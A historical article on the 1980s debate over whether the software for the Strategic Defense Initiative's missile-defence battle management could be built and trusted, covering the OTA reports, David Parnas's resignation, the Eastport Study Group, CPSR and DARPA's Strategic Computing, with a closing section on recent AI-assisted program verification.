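# The Office of Technology Assessment's doubts about Strategic Defense Initiative battle-management software

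## The missile defence plan and OTA's first report, 1985

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", was a United States research programme of the 1980s into how to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Computers would have had to run most of the battle, and their software became one of the most disputed parts of the plan. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, examined the SDI in reports of 1985 and 1988. Its main doubt about the software was that nobody could test the complete system under the conditions in which it would have to work, short of a nuclear war.

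In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The next year the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research, which began with no agreed design to build. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), the Administration meant to do the research first, decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop a defence, and deploy one near the end of the century, alongside negotiated cuts in missiles on both sides if the Soviets would agree. OTA added that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort did not appear to be a goal of the programme, although some listeners had taken the speech to mean that. How good the software had to be depended on the goal, because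 a defence meant only to make Soviet planners unsure of success could still work despite failures that would defeat one meant to protect cities.

### What the software had to do

A Soviet long-range missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Its flight had three main phases, and OTA also counted a post-boost stage between the first two. In the boost phase, the engines burned and all the warheads were still together on one rocket. In the post-boost stage, the missile's upper part released the warheads along with decoys, objects meant to pass for warheads. In midcourse, the warheads and decoys coasted through space. In the terminal phase, the last 30 to 60 seconds, they fell back through the atmosphere, where air resistance slowed the light decoys and made it possible to tell them from the warheads.

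Planners wanted a layer of defence for each phase of a missile's flight. OTA explained that the boost-phase layer had the most potential, because a single hit could remove tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys. Against the missiles of 1985, the defence would have had about 700 seconds to attack a rocket and its upper stage. The Soviets could cut that to about 50 seconds by using faster-burning rockets and releasing the warheads and decoys more quickly, but this would reduce the payload by perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

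Battle management meant running the defence during an attack. OTA defined it as allocating resources, since every sensor and weapon had limited power or fuel and could cover only a certain region for a certain time. Within a layer, the software had to find and track objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target, check which shots had hit and reassign the weapons. Between layers, it had to pass on information from earlier layers, apply the rules of engagement, and balance defending targets on the ground against defending the system's own satellites. It also had to filter a mass of data down to the few things commanders needed to see.

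OTA said that, for the terminal layer alone, the system would need to match interceptors to targets in a fraction of a second per target. People could write the rules beforehand, but they could hardly choose targets one by one, and they would have almost no time to repair a program that went wrong. OTA therefore expected designers to make the system run with as little human intervention as possible. It also worried that the defence might switch itself on in error. The Soviets would almost certainly notice, and in a tense period that could start or worsen a crisis.

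### The Fletcher panel's findings

The House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had asked OTA for the study. OTA aimed to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of OTA, wrote in *Reassessing the Office of Technology* that such assessments usually cost $500,000 and took one to two years, and that OTA's board had to approve each one before release. For this study OTA recruited an outside advisory panel of 21 people, including the physicist Richard Garwin, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and the strategist Colin Gray, but took sole responsibility for the text.

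On software, OTA relied heavily on the Fletcher panel, a Defense Department study of 1983–84 that devoted its fifth volume to battle management and computing. The most pessimistic statements about software in OTA's report came from this panel, which the department had asked to find out how a missile defence might be built.

The panel was not very worried about hardware. It thought suitable computers would probably exist by the time they were needed, and that existing technology could already move data between the parts of the system fast enough. Its arithmetic supports this. To track 30,000 objects at about 200 bits each, the system would hold about 6 million bits, roughly the contents of 350 double-spaced typed pages, and could transmit them all within a second. OTA remarked that 30,000 was not a very cautious number, but the panel had also considered 100,000 and 300,000, and even the largest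 figure would increase the data only tenfold.

The panel compared the software for the new system with that of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence designed, according to *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, a history of that project, to protect Minuteman missile bases. The United States completed only one Safeguard complex, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976. Safeguard covered only the terminal phase and the end of midcourse, yet it required more than 2 million lines of code. The panel judged that the new software would be three to five times more complex and might need over 10 million lines. OTA noted that by 1985 newer estimates were considerably higher. No one person would be able to understand all of the software. Writing it would probably require programs that write programs, and the panel expected that computers would also be used to test its reliability.

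The panel concluded that battle management could survive an attack as well as the rest of the defence could if each sensor processed its own images and sent on only a target's position. The system would then have less data to move and no central computer whose loss could disable it. This structure would help against attacks and hardware failures, but copies of the same faulty program on many satellites would still share the fault.

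The panel said there would be "no way, short of conducting a war", to test a deployed system fully, and that the problem of end-to-end testing had "no complete technical solution". Instead, it proposed credible tests of subsystems and partial functions, and constant monitoring of the system's health in peacetime. It admitted that somebody would have to set the standard for the safety and security of weapons release "by fiat", based on informed consensus and a judgment of risks. OTA said it agreed with these conclusions.

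Tests of a radar's software can find faults in it, and monitoring can show that a satellite has stopped working. Neither can reproduce an attack by an enemy who has studied the defence, with tens of thousands of objects arriving at once amid nuclear explosions. The panel seems to have understood this, since it wrote of establishing the system's "credibility". It had also said that American leaders and voters would accept no missile defence unless people widely believed that it would be safe in peacetime and effective in war.

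### Herbert Lin's argument

OTA also reported a stronger claim than the panel's, made by Herbert Lin, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985). A draft had circulated widely since February of that year under the title *Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?* According to OTA's summary, Lin held that nobody could produce error-free software of such size and complexity without "extensive operational testing in realistic environments". Lin also held that without those tests nobody could be sure of having removed every catastrophic design flaw, even with automated programming.

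Lin brought the case to general readers that December in Scientific American. According to the summary line of his article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, reliable software for the purpose "may be impossible". *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Adams, sets out the steps of the argument. Developers must foresee every situation, such as a Soviet missile heading for East Germany, and specify what the program should do in it. Components that work well enough alone can cause trouble when engineers combine them and run the whole system near its limits. Debugging is of limited help because many errors are hard to reproduce, and each repair has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new one. Ordinary large systems become dependable over years of use, as people find and remove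 the remaining faults, but a missile defence would not get that period of use.

Lin backed this with cases. *Software Horror Stories*, a catalogue on a Tel Aviv University website, repeats several of them from the article. The closest to missile defence is Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships. In its first operational test aboard the cruiser Ticonderoga, Aegis missed six of 16 targets because of faulty software, although it had been through simulations and small-scale tests. The test range never presented more than three targets at a time. In another case, from June 1985, the SDIO wanted to bounce a laser off a mirror on the space shuttle. The laser stood on a mountain 10,023 feet high, but the shuttle's program treated the figure as nautical miles and turned the mirror the wrong way.

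These are good examples of errors that careful people overlooked until the real event. But they are a selection of failures, so they don't show how often large systems worked the first time. Aegis did hit ten of its targets, and the Navy learned about the errors in time to correct them, whereas Lin argued that the operators of a missile defence would learn about theirs during the war.

Others thought the argument would also count against systems already in use. Martin Moore, a software analyst at the electronics company RCA, replied to a similar claim by David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an SDIO advisory panel in June 1985. In the August issue of an electronic digest, Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), Moore pointed out that the country relied on systems that nobody could test fully, such as the early-warning network and the system at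 Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. Moore had written most of the central software for the Cape Canaveral system. Nobody would blow up a missile just to test that system, yet he considered the risk of failure acceptably low.

The comparison is limited because each system has an advantage that a missile defence would lack. The Cape Canaveral system monitors rockets whose design its programmers know, and no opponent is trying to fool it. The early-warning network processes real signals every day, so some of its mistakes show up as false alarms.

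John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected on principle. He wrote in Neumann's digest that September that if the physics allowed a good defence, people could write and verify the programs, though it would be quite difficult. He expected the work to involve some computer-checked proofs and a special effort against the most serious kinds of bug. McCarthy was right that no law of computer science rules out such a program. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the difficulties Lin described began with the specification, which had to anticipate how an enemy would behave.

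### One problem among thirteen

In its chapter on feasibility, OTA itself listed software among thirteen outstanding technical problems for a layered defence with much of its equipment in space, but did not predict that the software would fail. Software was sixth on the list, which also included making sensors resistant to blinding, turning sensors and weapons quickly from one target to the next, telling decoys from warheads, building power supplies that needed no maintenance for years, and getting the first satellites into orbit before the Soviets could destroy them. OTA judged that failure on any one of the thirteen could make many versions of the space-based plan impractical, and that it was too early to say how likely success was. OTA's *SDI* (1988) was the office's first report to find a significant probability that software would make the defence fail catastrophically.

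In the software item, OTA asked for programs that the United States could trust enough "to make major changes in defense strategy" without having tried them in battle. The confidence required therefore depended on how the country planned to use the defence. A government that kept its missiles for retaliation would need less confidence in the software than one that planned to give them up.

On operational feasibility, OTA first considered a problem that engineers know how to solve. Suppose that a defence has 100 battle stations in orbit, that ten of them will have to fight, and that each has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years. About one station a year will then need repair, and 10 to 30 percent more stations will cover the gaps. OTA then raised "a totally different question, and a more serious one", which was whether the whole system would perform well in its first realistic battle.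 Its first example was the battle-management software, with 10 million or more lines of code. The other examples concerned physics, such as how badly nuclear explosions in space would dazzle sensors or damage electronics, and laboratory work and underground tests might never settle them. OTA particularly feared "common mode" failure, in which one cause disables several layers together and spare satellites don't help.

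### Layers that fail together

The danger is easiest to see in OTA's most ambitious example, a nearly perfect defence against 20,000 warheads, which assumed that the Soviets would more than double their force in response to the American defence. To succeed, it could let through no more than one or two warheads in a thousand. OTA calculated that four layers could manage this if each stopped only 80 percent of what reached it. The first two layers would leave 800 warheads and the third 160. The fourth would leave 32:

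20,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 32

No single layer here is very good. The overall result comes from multiplying the layers' failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. OTA stated this condition outright and extended it to the sensors and battle-management computers behind each layer. The condition is hard to meet because battle management exists partly to connect the layers, by passing tracks and identifications from one to the next.

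The following figures extend OTA's example as an illustration; apart from the first row they are not OTA's own estimates.

| What happens | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|
| All four layers work independently at 80 percent | 32 |
| One layer fails completely | 160 |
| Two layers fail completely | 800 |
| A shared fault cuts all four layers to 40 percent | 2,592 |
| A shared fault disables all four layers | 20,000 |

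Suppose a flaw in shared software has a small probability *p* of disabling the whole defence, and that otherwise the layers behave as OTA assumed. The average number of warheads getting through is then 32 × (1 − *p*) + 20,000 × *p*. With *p* at 1 percent, the average is about 232, seven times the original figure, and better interceptors could not bring it below 200 even if the layers otherwise worked perfectly. To keep the average within OTA's limit of two in a thousand, or 40 warheads, *p* would have to stay below about one in 2,500. Somebody would have to show that a program of 10 million lines met that standard without a single realistic trial.

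Lin and Moore argued over this assumption in the month that OTA's report came out. Moore had posted a table of failure probabilities for a defence with many separate platforms. Lin objected that it treated the failures as independent, when the failure of one platform made others more likely to fail. Moore agreed and published a second table, for 100 platforms, in Neumann's digest of 12 September. It assumed that a shared fault had already knocked out one platform. If the fault had a 70 percent chance of affecting any other platform, there was about an even chance that at least 30 would still respond correctly. At 95 percent, the chance that at least ten would do so fell below 3 percent. Moore wrote that reliability theory could put numbers on independent failures, but that coupled failures might come from unknown flaws in the design or unknown actions by an enemy, and he had no idea how likely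 they were by comparison.

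## David Parnas's resignation and the Eastport Study Group's answer

David Parnas based his case against the software on hidden design flaws and the enemy's actions, the two unknowns that Moore could not quantify. He was a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, and had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. In May 1985 he joined the SDIO's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, later known as the Eastport Study Group. Its ten members received $1,000 a day to identify the computing problems a missile defence would have to overcome and to recommend research on them.

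Parnas spent two weeks writing papers on those problems and came to believe that the panel would not solve them. He resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, no other scientist working for the SDIO was known to have quit. Parnas sent eight short essays with his resignation letter. He published all eight in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), where he wrote that his conclusions did not rest on politics.

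### Why tests say less about software

Parnas began with the difference between software and other engineering products. An engineer who has tested a beam under five tons and under ten can be fairly sure how it will behave under seven, because a small change in the load causes only a small change in the result. Digital systems jump from one state to another, so a test of one case may reveal nothing about the next. If a system has only a few states, engineers can test them all. They can also trust a computer chip with a great many states, because it consists largely of copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Software has far more states and little repetition. For example, a program with just 60 yes-or-no settings has about a billion billion possible states, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

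Parnas explained that most software is useful despite its errors because programming is "a trial and error craft". Companies release a program when new errors are being found slowly enough to satisfy managers, and users find many of the rest. Military software matures the same way. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to change it, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

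Like Lin, Parnas argued that a missile defence would get no such period of use, since nobody could test it realistically beforehand or repair it during the battle. He added that its programmers would have to choose how to recognise targets and filter out noise without knowing how Soviet warheads and decoys would behave, and the Soviets could change some of that behaviour on the day of an attack. Programmers whose software must meet strict deadlines usually plan for the heaviest possible load, but here the enemy would decide the load, as well as which satellites and communication links still worked.

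Designers can make some software keep working when parts of a system fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought battle management met none of these conditions.

Parnas argued that no one could have enough confidence in the SDI battle-management software before its first battle. He judged how much confidence was enough by Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. He did not require the software to be perfect, and he believed that the military programs in daily use probably contained errors too.

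### Four remedies that Parnas rejected

Parnas specialised in software engineering, but he did not think better engineering would solve the problem. In 1977 the managers of two Navy laboratories had asked him to try out academic methods by building a second version of a Navy program. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still running in 1985. It showed that programmers could write precise requirements and divide a real military program into well-defined modules. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, however, and worked best for people who had built something similar before. Even a module to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape was unexpectedly hard to design, because nobody on the project had experience with such models. Nobody had experience of missile defence on the SDI's scale either. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system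 even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

Parnas's main target in artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program made of rules of thumb collected from human specialists. Developers add a rule whenever they find a case the old rules miss, and Parnas thought the resulting program was even harder to predict than ordinary code. He also doubted that there were specialists to consult, since he knew of nobody who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

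Automatic programming meant giving a computer a specification and letting it write the program. Parnas had heard it promised throughout his career, and in his view the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than those already available. People also made mistakes in specifications, and for the SDI they lacked the information to write one they could trust.

Program verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, faced the same difficulty. Parnas also wrote that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, that long proofs read only by their authors were unreliable, and that no technique could handle unknown hardware failures. But he considered the missing specification a more serious problem than program size, because without it he would not know what a proof meant even if he had one.

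### The claim about money

In his eighth essay, Parnas wrote that several people had told him they knew nobody could build the software, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. He asked whether this was honest, since the public was paying in the hope of getting a defence, but said he was no expert on moral questions and left that one open. He objected more firmly that the SDIO was a poor judge of research. None of the panel's members had built battle-management software, he wrote, and all of them stood to profit if the programme continued.

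Parnas (1987) was blunter in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with the Canadian publication Peace Magazine. He said that old friends had written to him defending any way of getting more money for their research. By then he also called the SDI dangerous, because it would lead to more nuclear weapons.

The technical claim can be true even if the claim about money is false. Whether researchers misled the public depended on what the government had promised. A researcher who thought the software untrustworthy could honestly take money to study a defence meant only to complicate a Soviet attack, if the sponsors described it that way. The panel's stake in the programme was a reason to check its work carefully, but it did not affect whether the software would run.

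### The panel's case for a different design

Some who disagreed with Parnas told the Los Angeles Times that he had acted too hastily, since the panel existed to explore such problems. Charles Seitz, a panel member from the California Institute of Technology, said he was not convinced "that it's either feasible or infeasible". By December Seitz had put together the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), based on 17 days of meetings. The report concluded that technology available "within the next several years" could provide the computers and the software, but it still called battle management, together with command and communications, the most important problem in strategic defence.

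The panel agreed with Parnas on many points. It said that software of this size would certainly contain errors, and that no breakthrough would produce 10 million error-free lines of code. It did not expect automatic programming, verification or artificial intelligence to be enough on their own. It judged most of the designs it had seen infeasible, because their software was too complicated and nobody could test them adequately. Contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and then added battle management, which they expected to be less than 5 percent of the cost. The panel wanted engineers to design the software and the rest of the defence together, and to accept more expensive hardware if that made the software simpler.

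The panel preferred a design that resembled a military chain of command. Satellites near one another would form a battle group to track and attack the missiles within its reach. Higher levels would receive summaries, set priorities and control the authority to fire. The panel reasoned that missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so coordination over longer distances could be allowed more time. A battle group might update its tracks every hundredth of a second, while the picture of the whole battle might be updated once a second.

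The main attraction of groups that could each fight alone was that engineers could test one and infer how the whole defence would perform. The panel compared this with the country's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested in a full-scale war either. If a type of missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could apply that rate to the whole force, because one missile's malfunction did not generally cause another's.

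The panel thought that simulation more thorough than any before it could "largely (but not completely)" replace ordinary testing. It proposed several independent simulators that could check one another, teams that would invent attacks, and tests that would send simulated data to satellites already in orbit. It also advised the SDIO to fund several prototypes, starting at about 25 person-years each, and to be ready to start again when one failed.

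Other proposals were meant to limit the harm from errors that remained. Different companies would write different versions of the software, so that one mistake would not appear in all of them. Programs would check their own results as they ran, for instance by attaching units to every number. This might have caught the space shuttle's mirror error of that June, if someone had entered the mountain's height with its unit. Programs would also track uncertainty. A count of 600 launches with a margin of error of 400 should make commanders doubt the warning, while a margin of four would support a decision to activate the defence.

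### The price of loose coordination

If battle groups don't coordinate, two of them may shoot at the same missile while another missile escapes. The Eastport Study Group estimated from preliminary analysis and simulations that platforms choosing their own targets in the boost phase would need only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. In its 1988 report, OTA restated this as a need for about 20 percent more space-based interceptors if platforms did not share tracks. OTA noted in a footnote that the analysis and assumptions behind the figure were not available.

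A simple model, not the panel's, shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose that every shot destroys its target, but that each platform picks its target at random and cannot see which missiles others have chosen or already hit. Destroying a fraction *f* of the missiles would take about −ln(1 − *f*) shots per missile, compared with *f* shots per missile under perfect coordination.

| Share of missiles to destroy | Extra shots needed without coordination |
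|---|---|
| 30 percent | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 39 percent |
| 80 percent | 101 percent |

Real platforms would do better than this, because each could target nearby missiles first and watch for hits. The panel's figure may well be right for the cases it simulated. But the penalty rises steeply as the defence becomes more ambitious, and nobody outside the panel could tell how ambitious its cases were without knowing its assumptions.

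The panel also made an exception for midcourse, where it wanted groups to share information so that too many warheads would not converge on one area. It reasoned that sharing information could substantially reduce the number of warheads getting through, but admitted that the coordination would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation.

### Other experts who thought it possible

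Frederick Brooks supported the panel's side before a Senate subcommittee. OTA quotes him as seeing "no reason why we could not build the kind of software system" that the SDI required, using existing methods. His testimony carries weight because he had written at length, in *The Mythical Man-Month*, about why large software projects go wrong. But he was speaking about building the system, while Parnas doubted that anyone could trust it once built. The two had similar views on specifications. Brooks wrote in 1987 that arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the software task.

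John McCarthy had drafted a longer objection than the one he posted in Neumann's digest. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file dated 28 July, he argued that nobody yet knew what the programs would have to do, because the sensors and weapons were still in research, so critics were arguing in general terms. He suggested computer-checked proofs, which he also mentioned in the digest, and testing the software in simulated environments more demanding than the real one. He noted that the enemy's devices for getting past the defence would also depend on hard-to-debug programs, and that a defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

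The last two points are fair, and the essays don't really answer them. An attacker's software might fail too, and a Soviet planner could not count on an American failure. McCarthy's point about unknown requirements supports Parnas's argument as much as it weakens it, since programmers can't use simulation or proof to discover a requirement that depends on an enemy's secret.

McCarthy also cited AT&T's electronic switching software, which he said was about as long as the proposed SDI program and had worked when the company turned it on without an end-to-end test. But people who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems wrote in a letter to Congress, which OTA quotes, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network.

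### Whether decentralisation answers Parnas

Parnas appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 December and said that his criticisms also covered decentralised designs, Gordon (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Danny Cohen, who had signed the Eastport report's acknowledgments, replied that engineers could build adequate software without any breakthrough.

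The panel had a good reply to the objections about size and internal complexity. Smaller programs are easier to understand, and a fault that depends on one battle group's circumstances need not stop the others. Engineers could also test a battle group in orbit, which they could never do with a single program controlling the whole defence.

The reply is less convincing about enemy decoys. A missile test resembles the missile's real task because the target stays where it is, but a test of a battle group would use decoys made by American engineers. If the Soviets used a kind of decoy that nobody had foreseen, every group might misjudge it in the same way, however well each had done in tests. Hiring different companies would help guard against programming errors, but the companies would probably work from the same intelligence about Soviet weapons. The Eastport Study Group itself wanted research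 into whether separate teams tend to make the same errors, since shared errors would count against the method.

Some of the complexity would also return at the boundaries between groups. OTA pointed out that battle managers without their neighbours' tracks would have to keep more tracks of their own and might have to sort warheads from decoys themselves. Sharing only a few tracks would hardly simplify the design, because exchanging a little data reliably requires about the same procedures as exchanging a lot. Even groups that exchanged no messages would affect one another, since every warhead that one layer missed would add to the next layer's work. OTA warned that poor performance early in the battle could overload the later layers.

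Decentralisation therefore deals with much of what Parnas said about size and little of what he said about specifications.

### AI-written code and machine-checked proofs

Parnas's forecast covered 20 years, and the work that most challenges it came later. His 500-line limit on programs that could be proved correct no longer holds. seL4, the core of a small operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts its proofs at roughly 200,000 lines. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), the original verification took 22 person-years. If effort grew only in proportion to code size, verifying a program of 10 million lines would take about 25,000 person-years.

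AI has since made both programming and proving much less work. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, described a compiler of 100,000 lines that AI agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000. In February, he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could prove it correct. By June, a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language for writing and checking proofs, described a smaller success, in which a general-purpose AI had translated the zlib compression library into Lean and proved the code correct. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), published in July, an ordinary coding agent wrote complete proofs without human intervention. A computer checks every step of such proofs, which largely answers Parnas's worry about long proofs that nobody reads.

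Larger programs were still difficult that summer. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 multi-module software projects and asked them to write the code and prove that it met 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent completed 27 projects. Many of the failures involved properties that spanned several modules or the consistency of protocols. The connections between battle groups would depend on the same things. People had written or reviewed all the specifications, but some still contained errors that only formal checks revealed.

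These advances would help a missile defence most with rules that don't depend on the enemy. The Eastport Study Group had already suggested proofs for the programs that controlled weapons release and secure communications. Engineers can state in advance that no interceptor may launch without valid authority, and an AI could now do much of the work of proving that a program obeys this rule.

It is harder to state a theorem about the battle itself. The theorem for zlib is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. A comparable theorem for missile defence might be that, for every attack in a certain set, the defence stops at least a given share of the warheads. An AI might prove it, but people would first have to describe the set, and the Soviets could choose an attack outside it. Machine learning has a similar limitation, because although it no longer needs experts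 to supply rules for recognising decoys, it needs examples or good simulations of them.

Even for ordinary software, researchers now see specification as a major obstacle. *Intent Formalization* (2026) warns that plausible code can silently depart from what its user wanted. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that, as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck shifts to turning informal intentions into the right formal specification, and *AuXSpec* (2026) calls specification a fundamental barrier. *Pre-QED* (2026) proposes working out every legal use of a piece of software automatically from its code and documentation. This can work when a program's environment consists of other programs that people can inspect. The SDI's programmers would have had no documentation for Soviet decoys, and the Soviets would have had good reason to use them in ways the programmers had not considered.

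## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

When Parnas resigned, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of computer scientists in California, had been warning since the early 1980s that computers might start a nuclear war by mistake. It circulated his essays and took the case against the SDI's software to the public. Its leaders had already made a similar case against Strategic Computing, a Pentagon programme to develop artificial intelligence for the armed forces.

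### How CPSR began

*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to a mailing list on nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started in 1981. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a military computer system for air defence. Researchers and graduate students from Stanford joined the discussions. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit in early 1983. It modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members spoke against nuclear war as doctors. At its peak in 1988–89, CPSR had 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters.

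CPSR's members wrote software, designed hardware or did research, and most had secure jobs. Military money dominated American computer science at the time, but the Xerox laboratory was known as a place where people could work without pressure to apply for it. Criticism still had consequences. A major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and Finn and DuPont write that some members lost opportunities because so much research depended on the military.

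CPSR's founders debated whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Lucy Suchman often led these discussions. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers, and CPSR mostly did so in its early years. An advertisement for the San Jose Mercury News warned that "computer failure or human error, singly or in combination" could accidentally set off a nuclear war. Reliability was a sensible choice because programmers knew from experience how programs fail, but had no special authority on the arms race.

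### DARPA's plan and CPSR's criticism

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, issued its plan, *Strategic Computing*, on 28 October 1983, seven months after Reagan's speech. DARPA proposed to develop "a broad line of machine intelligence technology" and to demonstrate it on critical defence problems. It wanted to advance chips, computer designs and artificial intelligence together. The programme lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme.

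Each of the armed services had its own demonstration. The Army would get self-driving vehicles, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to assist in the cockpit, and the Navy battle management software for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that the planners looked for projects that would suit the expected technology and intrigue the services, then set research targets to match. For example, a computer was to understand 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place. Finn and DuPont add that DARPA's managers included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress.

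Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. They wrote that artificial intelligence systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this a fundamental limit on reliability, so they opposed using such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences. However clever the program is, designers can prepare it for more situations but cannot check its behaviour in those they have not thought of, which an enemy has an incentive to create.

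People also misjudge unexpected situations, so the criticism must compare the machine with the officer it would replace. CPSR's leaders partly addressed this by objecting only where a single mistaken decision could be catastrophic.

DARPA mostly defended the programme by describing what the technology could offer. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, the agency told Congress that the armed forces might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. Many computer scientists, including some at the Xerox laboratory, supported the programme because they thought it could change research in their field for generations. Jonathan Jacky, a critic who wrote a chapter on the programme in 1987, criticised both groups. On a web page that collects his writings, *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* describes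 the Defense Department's replies as "blustering" and accuses the programme's academic defenders of evasion.

A better defence than these is that some of the demonstrations, such as a pilot's associate or a planning aid for a fleet commander, give advice, and an officer can reject bad advice. This argument would not cover vehicles that attack on their own, and it is weaker the less time the officer has. Someone with a second to decide, or less in the SDI's terminal layer, will usually have to accept the computer's advice.

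The programme ended in 1993 without settling the argument. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic computing*, credit it with significant technological successes, but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence or solved the problem of coordinating its many research projects.

### Taking the argument to the SDI

CPSR's speakers called the SDI "an armed early warning system", linking it to the group's first worry, false alarms from early-warning computers. People have some time to doubt such an alarm, but a missile defence would respond at once. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter described a national tour with a slide show on the dangers of computers in war. By 1987 the group argued in its training material for speakers that nobody could test the system, that an unexpected form of attack might defeat it even if it worked, and that nobody could write trustworthy code that complex.

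Jacky brought the subject to a wider readership with "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", an article in the June 1985 issue of The Atlantic. It appeared before Parnas resigned at the end of that month. Jacky believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for the SDI. It also introduced general readers to artificial intelligence and explained why large programs are unreliable.

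On 21 October 1985, CPSR's Boston chapter helped to sponsor a forum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where the SDIO could make its own case. James Ionson, the office's director of science and technology, gave estimates for five stages of defence, which The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported the following week. He began with 1,400 missiles, of which 10 percent would survive the boost phase. The remaining 140 would release 1,400 warheads, and four further stages would stop 80, 70, 80 and 95 percent of those that reached them:

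1,400 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84

Ionson described the result as an 85 percent chance that only one warhead would get through. But 0.84 is the average number of warheads getting through, not a probability. If every interception were independent, the chance of one or none getting through would be about 79 percent. The assumption of independence matters much more than this error, because a fault in shared software that halved the success rate of every stage would let about 950 warheads through.

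The physicist Vera Kistiakowsky replied that the percentages were purely hypothetical and that "their charming presentation does not make them real". Shaoul Ezekiel, an MIT engineering professor, thought that research should go ahead even when things looked impossible on paper. Ionson said that the government was only doing research at that stage.

### The debate at MIT

CPSR also sponsored a 1985 debate at MIT titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist known for his criticism of artificial intelligence, spoke against the SDI. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen of the Eastport Study Group defended its feasibility. The event drew national press coverage, and Jacky reported on it in the fall issue of CPSR's newsletter.

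Bowyer later built a university course around the recording (*"Star Wars" Revisited*, 2002). The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, began by explaining what the defence would have to do. Some of the audience laughed when he mentioned that planners wanted "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, because they knew that being consistent conflicts with being distributed. If many satellites each hold a copy of the tracks, every change takes time to reach the others, and some messages may never arrive. Either the copies differ for a while or the satellites wait for one another, which they would have little time to do in a battle.

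Parnas said that "it is absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". By "know" he meant everyday confidence, like a driver's confidence that the car will start when the key turns. According to Bowyer's summary in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance.

Seitz answered that feasibility depended much more on the system's architecture than on software engineering methods, and outlined the hierarchical design his panel had recommended. Cohen, replying to Parnas's published papers, suggested that the software's size might become "an asset rather than a liability". This missed Parnas's main point, because he said his argument did not depend on the program's size. Cohen's reply was a stronger objection to CPSR's own speakers, who stressed size and complexity.

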